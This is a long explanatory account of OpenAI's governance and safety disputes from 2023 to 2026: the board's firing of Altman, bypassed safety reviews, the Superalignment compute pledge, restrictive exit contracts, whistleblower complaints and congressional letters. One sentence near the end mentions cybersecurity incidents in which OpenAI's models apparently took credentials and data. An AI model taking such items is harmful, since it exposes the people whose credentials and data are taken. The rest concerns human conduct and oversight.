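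WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but the evidence is not public. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. At the time, OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) referred to an investigation report that OpenAI had decided not to publish, but Farrow and Marantz later reported that the lawyers had briefed the committee orally and never produced a written report.

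According to the summary, the board's decision came from a breakdown of trust with Altman. It did not arise from concerns about:

- product safety or security
- the pace of development
- OpenAI's finances
- its statements to investors, customers or business partners

WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. According to the summary, his conduct "did not mandate removal".

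WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to fire him does not clear him, because that conduct may still have given the board good grounds for doing so. WilmerHale also judged that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the board's reasons, so the directors did act because they thought Altman was not candid with them. The summary does not state whether they were right.

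### The former directors' account

Toner gave her first long interview in May 2024, on a podcast. She said Altman had made the board's job difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She rejected the theory, popular in the week of the firing, that a technical advance had alarmed the directors.

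Toner's examples vary in seriousness. The best known is that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In Altman's defence, the underlying model had been available to software developers since March 2022, and staff had considered the chatbot a minor research preview. Another is that he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company without telling the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Toner also said that in October 2023, after she had co-written a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to try to force her off the board. The directors were already discussing whether to fire him by then.

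In the example most relevant to safety claims, Toner said Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, making it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked.

Taylor replied that OpenAI was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and repeated WilmerHale's finding that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security (Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*). Shear had similarly written during the crisis that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

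Taylor's and Toner's accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Taylor denied that the directors had acted because they thought a product was dangerous, but Toner had not claimed that they did. She complained that they could not find out whether one was. Sutskever's view involved both safety and trust, since he described Altman's treatment of his executives as "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

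### Three failures of the Deployment Safety Board

Most of the specific allegations about safety involve the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint review panel with Microsoft. Reports often confuse the incidents. Two of them happened about a year apart and concern different models, and a third concerns changes to GPT-4.

| | Changes to GPT-4 | Test in India | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
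| When | Winter 2022 | Late 2022 | 2023 |
| What reportedly happened | Altman told directors that the panel had approved three changes; it had approved one | Microsoft tried out an early GPT-4 on the public before the panel had approved it | Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need the panel's review; the top lawyer denied it |
| Who found out, and how | Toner, by asking for the documents | McCauley, from an employee after a board meeting | Murati, by asking the lawyer |
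| Strongest evidence | Journalists' accounts | Microsoft's own admission | Murati's sworn testimony |

The figures for the three changes come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the account of Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman.

**The India test.** Microsoft ran this test and eventually admitted that the panel had approved it only afterward. Whether Altman did anything wrong is less clear. According to a Wall Street Journal account retold by Windows Central, McCauley heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, Altman was to blame for not mentioning it only if he had found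 out by the date of the meeting, and no public account establishes that he had.

Campbell also testified about this incident. Her concern was the precedent it set for how companies would handle later, more powerful models (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

**GPT-4 Turbo.** OpenAI announced this cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4 on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing. In a recorded deposition heard in court on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's (Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Hagey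 had already told the story in a book and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo (TechCrunch, *Sam Altman firing drama detailed in new book excerpt*).

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati by asking an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review (Piedmont Exedra). This conflicts with Murati's evidence. She described exposing a false excuse for skipping the review, so in her account the process held rather than failing completely.

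According to Business Insider's report of the trial, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". Either the reporter or the witness had merged the two incidents, because GPT-4 Turbo did not exist when Microsoft ran its test in India.

### What the witnesses said in 2026

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and in May the jury rejected his claims (Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board or whether OpenAI followed its own safety procedures. The testimony is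 still useful because people who had previously spoken to reporters, often anonymously, gave their accounts under oath.

Toner said that no single event caused the firing and that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described repeated crises and a culture in which others at the company copied Altman's dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. According to Piedmont Exedra, she had joined the board in 2018 believing that its structure could resist investors, but the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

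Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, said that the company had shifted from research towards products and had closed both of its long-term safety teams. The closures came after the firing, so they cannot have helped cause it, but they support her view of the company's direction. She also thought the directors who joined after the crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced. On cross-examination, she said that xAI, Musk's AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

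Altman rejected this portrayal. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. Musk's lawyers confronted him with the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, and with older criticism from his career (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). When Farrow and Marantz asked him about the same criticism earlier in the year, he attributed it to a tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career.

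Several of these people had something to gain. Musk owned a competitor to OpenAI, and so did Murati by then. Murati and Sutskever also acknowledged limits to their evidence. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", although one of her examples was a false statement about a safety review. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had taken some of what he wrote on Murati's word without checking it. If the directors relied on his memo and the memo relied on Murati, they had fewer independent witnesses than there are names on the list. WilmerHale's criticism that the directors had skipped a full inquiry looks fair.

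Even so, the accounts agree on how the safety process worked. In each of the three incidents, the truth came out because one person happened to ask or hear about it. Nothing in the process alerted the directors when someone bypassed the panel or misreported its decisions. The directors relied on the chief executive to report the results of safety reviews, so they could learn little about the chief executive from those reviews.

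The automatic reports to directors in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which came out a month after the crisis, dealt with part of this problem.

### Board seats, investors and nonprofit control

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart, also joined the board. OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and created new board committees. It presented these changes as improvements to its governance, which the new board had promised in the week after Altman's return, so they are among the better-supported effects of the crisis. They came from a revolt by insiders rather than from press coverage or a government request. OpenAI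 added a safety committee in May.

The firing also seems to have prompted a federal investigation. On 28 February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal securities law, was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors and was examining Altman's internal communications. The directors' public accusation that Altman had not been candid was an obvious reason to investigate, and the SEC sent the company a subpoena in December, the month after they made it.

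Nine days after that report, OpenAI said in its summary of the WilmerHale review that the board had not acted out of concern about statements to investors. This helped the company, but it described the directors' motives, while the SEC wanted to know whether the statements were true. Directors who had trouble getting accurate information themselves might not have noticed if the statements were false.

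Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. Their experience had convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The other common reading is that the directors handled the firing badly. They gave the staff no evidence and had no successor who would stand by the decision, and a better-prepared board might have won.

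Both views have some merit. Campbell's reason for signing suggests that the directors could have kept some of the staff if they had explained themselves and shown that OpenAI would survive. But Thrive's money and Microsoft's job offers would have been there regardless, and most employees had much more at stake in the share sale than in the wording of a charity's mission. Two months after the firing, Aprill and colleagues wrote that the danger lay in directors who neglect their duty. OpenAI's directors had used their strongest power by firing the chief executive, and three of the four who did so were off the board within five days.

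## OpenAI's departing staff, their exit contracts and the senators' letters, May to September 2024

Ilya Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after the November 2023 crisis, but he did not announce his departure until 14 May 2024, the day after the company presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Jan Leike resigned within a day. The two had led the Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. By the end of the week OpenAI had disbanded the team and was moving its roughly 25 members to other work.

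Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." On 17 May he added that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was then building. They put much less weight on theoretical work about future systems, which had been the Superalignment team's purpose.

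### The promise of 20%

OpenAI worded its pledge of 20% of its compute in two ways when it announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In the first paragraph of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would spend that 20% "over the next four years" on "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

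The first paragraph suggests that the computing power was for the new team, but under the later passage other teams could use it too. In both passages, it is only for work on controlling superintelligent systems. OpenAI also wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make current products such as ChatGPT safer.

Neither passage specified how the 20% would be spread over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the first year, the researchers could therefore get as much as 20% or as little as 1% of the annual capacity of the computers OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI left most of the computing power to the fourth year, it could refuse nearly every request until mid-2026 and still keep its pledge.

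Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI allotted it a much smaller share in the quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman. Another said it had existed from the start, in which case revenge for the vote explains less of it than the timing suggests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

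On the loosest reading of the pledge, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken it, which is mostly a flaw in the pledge itself. The team had published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

In a letter on 31 July 2024, OpenAI told five senators who had asked about the 20% that it had committed the computing power "to AI safety over a multi-year period", and had always meant this to cover "safety efforts happening across our company". The 2023 announcement does support counting other teams' work. But OpenAI had widened the purpose from superintelligence to AI safety in general, and replaced four years with an unspecified number. AI safety in general includes training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI would have paid for anyway.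 The company could therefore meet much of its target by counting work that it had described in 2023 as separate. The press and the senators did get OpenAI to repeat its promise, but with terms that were easier to meet.

Kahn's sources all insisted on anonymity. Some feared for their jobs, and some feared losing equity they had already earned.

### What departing employees signed

The reason for that second fear had become public on 17 May, four days before Kahn's article, when Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Equity often made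 up most of an OpenAI employee's pay and could be worth millions of dollars.

The papers that later leaked show how the arrangement worked:

1. OpenAI granted its staff units in a holding company. A quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest month by month over the next three.
2. Under the holding company's agreement, which OpenAI (2023) adopted on 10 April of that year, anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". Otherwise the company would cancel all their units.
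3. Lawyers ordinarily use "general release" for a promise not to sue. But the agreement also said that the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could add other terms.
4. People who resigned received a letter repeating the 60-day rule, and then the release itself. In a copy that OpenAI (2024) prepared for one employee, the signer agrees to make no disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date. The signer also agrees to keep the terms from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
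5. In return the signer kept the units that had already vested, and got nothing else. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take the units back and charge the signer for its lawyers.

Even an employee who read the holding company's agreement carefully could have expected to sign away only the right to sue, because the ban on criticism was in a separate document that employees saw when they were leaving.

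Vox published a second article by Piper on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases OpenAI had given people seven days to sign, although the holding company's agreement allowed 60. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

Another former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then sent him new papers and threatened to shut him out of future tender offers. These occasional sales are the main way for staff to turn equity into cash, because a private company's shares have no public market. The holding company's agreement let its manager decide who could take part. OpenAI could therefore make someone's equity close to worthless for years and still say truthfully that it had never cancelled it.

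Agreements not to criticise a former employer are common in Silicon Valley, but a California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The threat may not have been enforceable against everyone, though few people with millions of dollars at stake would want to test it in court. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he’s embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for workplace rights, had severely restricted such clauses in severance agreements in 2023, though its decision did not protect supervisors.

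Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract and said publicly that he had given up a huge sum by refusing. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both statements can be true if the company had threatened to cancel his equity but had not yet done so.

### What Altman knew

On 18 May Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He also wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known.

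The leaked papers make this hard to accept in full. Altman had signed the holding company's agreement three times on its signature page. Jason Kwon had signed the exit letter that set out the 60-day rule, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019, and he took the blame for not catching it sooner.

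Altman's signature is weak evidence that he knew about the lifetime ban on criticism, because chief executives often sign long legal agreements without reading them and the clause he signed refers only to a release of claims. It is better evidence that he had approved the rule cancelling the vested equity of people who did not sign a release, which he said he had not known about. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction.

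Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a declaration to a federal court in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

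### From a denial to a general release in six days

OpenAI made concessions in stages. When Piper first asked, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Asked whether that was a change of policy, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." A day later Altman apologised and invited any worried former employee to contact him.

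On 22 May, the day of the second Vox article, Altman and other executives took questions about the contracts at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening OpenAI announced that it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it. The next day it sent them a memo. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce the clauses that barred them from recruiting its staff.

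OpenAI's change to its exit papers looks more like a direct result of outside pressure than any other change in 2023 and 2024. The main reason to doubt this is the company's own account. Altman said on 18 May that his team had been fixing the papers for "the past month or so", and Kwon's message to staff gave the same timing. If they were right, OpenAI had started the work before Vox published anything.

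Kwon's account is open to doubt. Representatives were still pressing people to sign within seven days that spring, and the spokesperson who first answered Piper did not mention any revision. But Kwon was writing to colleagues, some of whom would have known if he had made it up. Pressure may also have led to the discovery in April. A former employee with a lawyer had been challenging the papers, so somebody at OpenAI must have looked at them closely. If so, former staff began the process and reporters sped it up.

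OpenAI might well have removed the clause from future contracts without any press coverage, but nothing suggests that it had planned to release the people who had already signed. As late as 18 May, Altman was offering to deal with them one by one. The company released nearly everyone at once only after the signatures became public and staff had questioned Altman in person. That release probably would not have happened in 2024 without the two articles.

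Publicity explains OpenAI's decision to drop the clause better than legal risk does, because the company had kept using the clause after the labour board's decision the year before. The publicity may have made OpenAI's lawyers more nervous, though, since regulators and employment lawyers across the country could now read the contract. Employees deserve some of the credit along with the reporters. Former employees had leaked the papers, and current ones were angry. Six months earlier, staff had got Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave, so he had good reason to keep their support.

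The release also lasted beyond the immediate controversy. In April 2025, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a public court filing while much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. Eleven other former employees, including Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, joined the same brief. Under the old contract, all twelve would have been taking a large financial risk.

The release from non-disparagement clauses had limits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of former staff, because OpenAI left out anyone whose agreement was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Former staff still had a separate duty to keep OpenAI's business confidential. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell their equity at the same price as everyone else and that it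 did not expect this to change, but it did not promise to keep the practice.

On 30 May the essay *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had said publicly that they were free of them. The count of five means little, because the memo was recent and nobody had to make an announcement. It was more troubling that the essay's list included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. If they had signed, two of the officials responsible for judging OpenAI's models had at some point promised never to criticise the company.

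### Anthropic's own agreements

Anthropic had also used confidential non-disparagement agreements. That summer, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in an online discussion that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had put standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had recognized that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose that they had.

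McCandlish seemed to suggest that some agreements had merely been unclear about whether people could mention them. A commenter replied that this was false and that the terms had plainly required secrecy. McCandlish then wrote, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, asked the company to release him after the discussion started, and it did. He added in *Neel Nanda’s Shortform* that he had nothing very disparaging to say, though he disliked concealed agreements in general.

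Anthropic started removing the terms nine days after OpenAI's memo to former staff. McCandlish gave the company's mission as the reason and did not mention OpenAI. But Anthropic's mission had not changed between April and June, and the obvious difference was that OpenAI's contracts had just become a scandal. Anthropic's agreements were much milder than OpenAI's, since nobody stood to lose equity, but they could still keep a critic silent without the public knowing that the critic had anything to say.

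### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous. The other two had ties to Google DeepMind, and one of those was Nanda. Kokotajlo, the best known of the group, told the New York Times that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing to be the first there", in an article quoted by Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

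The signatories asked advanced AI companies for four things:

1. not to make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
2. to set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation
3. to let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
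4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

OpenAI had already granted most of the first request to its former staff. It had also opened an anonymous hotline in March, but the second request called for a channel that reached regulators and independent experts as well. The fourth request was the hardest for any company to accept, because an employee who sincerely believes that a model is dangerous may be wrong, and may publish something that helps a competitor or a thief. To address this, the signatories made publication a last resort, so a company that built a channel people trusted would seldom have to face it.

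### The complaint to the SEC

Some whistleblowers also went to the SEC. In a letter of 1 July to its chairman, Gary Gensler, they argued that OpenAI's contracts broke a rule against impeding people who want to report possible violations of securities law. The Washington Post published the letter on 13 July. The Senate letter that Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later sent to OpenAI quotes its four main charges. According to the whistleblowers, OpenAI:

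- had non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC
- required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- made staff keep secret the agreements that contained these violations
- made staff give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers

The exit release that leaked in May supports some of the charges better than others. Under one paragraph, nothing in the contract stops the employee from giving information to any state or federal agency, which weakens the first two charges. But in the same paragraph the employee waives any money recovered if an agency pursues a claim on the employee's behalf, and lawyers could disagree about whether that includes a whistleblower's reward. Seven paragraphs later, the employee promises not to disclose any proprietary information without written consent from the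 chief operating officer, and that paragraph has no exception for regulators. An employee reading the release without a lawyer might well have decided to say nothing. The complaint also covered OpenAI's employment agreements, so the whistleblowers may have had stronger examples.

They anticipated the reply that OpenAI had already changed its contracts. They wrote that enforcement was still "critical" because without it, other AI companies would keep signalling to employees that they must stay quiet.

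### How long OpenAI tested GPT-4o

On 12 July, a day before it published the complaint, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet its self-imposed May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been tight and the company was rethinking how it did this work.

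These accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. Everyone agreed that the tests took place before the release and that staff had to hurry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set no minimum time for testing, so a rushed test did not break it. The company eventually rated GPT-4o "medium", which allowed a release, and published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. The charge about the party is the serious one because, if managers had already decided to launch, acting on a bad result would have meant changing a fixed date despite high expectations. A week also left little time to repeat any test with an unclear result.

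This is one of the few episodes in which insiders described a framework in operation. Without their accounts, the public would have learned in August that GPT-4o had passed its safety tests, but not how quickly OpenAI had run them.

### The five senators' questions

On 22 July, the Democratic senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner and the independent Angus King sent Altman a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024). They cited the articles in Vox, Fortune, the New York Times and the Washington Post in footnotes and asked twelve questions covering most of the spring's allegations. The senators could do little more than send a letter; ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* noted that the chances of a comprehensive AI law that year were dwindling as the election approached.

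Kwon replied on 31 July, two weeks before the deadline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported his main points, and Warren and Trahan quoted other points.

| Question | What the senators asked | What OpenAI replied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Will it honour the 20% pledge, and how? If not, what share is it spending? | It upholds the pledge, as a commitment to AI safety in general; no figure for actual spending |
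| 2 | Will it refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, unless they are mutual |
| 3 | Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It has never cancelled vested equity and will not; no commitment on tender offers |
| 4 | How can staff raise concerns? Have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | It has had an anonymous "Integrity Line" since March; no answer on cybersecurity |
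| 6 | Does it follow the whistleblower rules that it sets for its suppliers? | Its handbook bans retaliation and allows reports to any government agency |
| 7 and 8 | Do independent experts test its systems before release, and will they have a role in governance? | A Deployment Safety Board approves models above a certain capability; a new Safety and Security Committee is reviewing its processes |
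| 9 | Will it give government agencies its next major model to test before release? | It is "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute |

The remaining questions covered security against theft (question 5), misuse after release (10), impact assessments of existing models (11) and the White House commitments (12). OpenAI mostly answered these with general descriptions of its safety work.

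The reply on tender offers is the most revealing, because Kwon answered a question about cancelling equity that the senators had not asked. They had evidently read the second Vox article closely, since they named the exact way OpenAI could punish a critic without cancelling equity. OpenAI had already talked to its staff about including former employees in these sales, and a plain yes would have conceded very little.

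OpenAI offered the senators very little that was new. It had opened the hotline in March and released former staff from non-disparagement terms in May. The senators did get the contract promise in writing, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to go back on it quietly.

Early access for the American institute is the most plausible effect of the senators' letter, but the letter probably did not bring it about. Altman announced the talks on the social network X after Kwon replied, and the institute signed its agreement with OpenAI on 29 August, five weeks after the senators wrote. But Altman said that his team "has been working" on the agreement, so the talks had already begun. Anthropic, which had received no letter from the five senators, signed the same kind of agreement on the same day. The senators may have influenced when OpenAI spoke about its agreement.

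### Grassley, Warren and Trahan

Senator Charles Grassley (2024), a Republican with a long record of defending whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's twice in July to ask for records. He had only three questions, and all of them called for documents or numbers:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and could he have copies of the new versions?
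- How many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to give information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed it?
- How many SEC investigations had the company faced, and how had they ended?

His second question was a neat way to test the whistleblowers' complaint. Any number above zero would mean that employees believed they needed permission to talk to their own government. (Grassley later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.)

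A week later, Warren and Trahan asked for evidence behind Kwon's assurances. In the U.S. Senate letter of 8 August, they asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for making one. They also asked whether the employee handbook or the employment agreement would govern if the two conflicted. That was a good question, because the leaked exit release contained a clause replacing all earlier agreements on the same subject, so the handbook's promise of protection might not help someone who later signed a stricter contract.

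They asked for an account of every time a product had bypassed OpenAI's safety procedures, and for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked whether the US AI Safety Institute could delay or stop a model. The agreement signed three weeks later did not give the institute that power.

Warren and Trahan's last questions were about Altman's investments, which were worth at least $2.8 billion and included some companies that did business with OpenAI. When OpenAI agreed to use content from Reddit, a discussion site in which he was a large shareholder, the value of his stake rose by $69 million. Warren and Trahan argued that such investments could give him a reason to release products quickly, and they asked whether the board had made him sell any of them or stay out of any decisions.

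None of these letters was a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose which questions to answer, and that has not changed. In September 2026, Representative Greg Casar complained to the company that it had withheld information he had requested a month earlier about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including what had happened to the credentials and data they took.

### The insiders' hearing

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee, which had questioned Altman in May 2023, heard testimony from four former insiders at AI companies but no current executives. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director; William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

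Toner told the senators that the leading companies were serious about building AI as capable as people, and that outsiders tended to dismiss that goal as marketing. She and Saunders both asked for legal protection for whistleblowers. Harris called voluntary self-regulation a myth. Congress did not act on their recommendations that year. California was already debating binding rules.

Saunders also came close to answering a question that OpenAI had skipped, which was whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. The five senators had asked it in July, after the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom the company later fired, had warned the board about weak security. OpenAI said it had not fired him for the warning. Saunders testified that for long periods while he worked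 there, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the White House that it would limit access to the weights of its unreleased models to staff who needed it.

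## OpenAI's safety committee and the state attorneys general, 2024 to 2026

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests that the board was responding to the resignations and the scandal over exit contracts. OpenAI (2024) mentioned neither in its announcement, and instead pointed out that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. Its closest acknowledgement of its critics was to welcome "a robust debate at this important moment".

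At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Four of its nine members were directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The other five were OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Altman and these five worked for OpenAI, so six of the nine members would be reviewing their own work or that of people who reported to them. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

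The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. OpenAI published the results on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the day before Helen Toner and William Saunders testified to the Senate. The most important change was to the committee itself. Altman and the five employees left, and Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chairman. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed.

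Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of every major model. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. Under the other recommendations, OpenAI would hire more security staff, restrict employees' access to information, look for more ways to explain its safety work, and explore more outside testing. It would also write a single framework with clear criteria for launches, which the committee would have to approve.

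By then the committee had reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had released an early version on 12 September, three days before the date on the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The committee's first known review therefore seems to have come before it formally had that authority.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

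Later that month, news outlets reported that OpenAI wanted to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The company published the plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would keep shares but have no more say than any other minority shareholder, so a safety committee of its board would have had no OpenAI operations to oversee.

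OpenAI argued for the change largely on financial grounds. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the company told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit structure. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied that capping returns at 100 times an investment hardly limits anyone's ability to raise funds.

The opponents wanted different things. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and twelve former employees supported him in court. The campaign group Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge, while the consumer group Public Citizen thought it had lost control long before. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, and it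 opposed a later version of the plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

Attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware had a say in the plan because OpenAI was still a charity, incorporated in Delaware and holding assets in California. Delaware's attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the plan, so OpenAI needed both to agree not to object.

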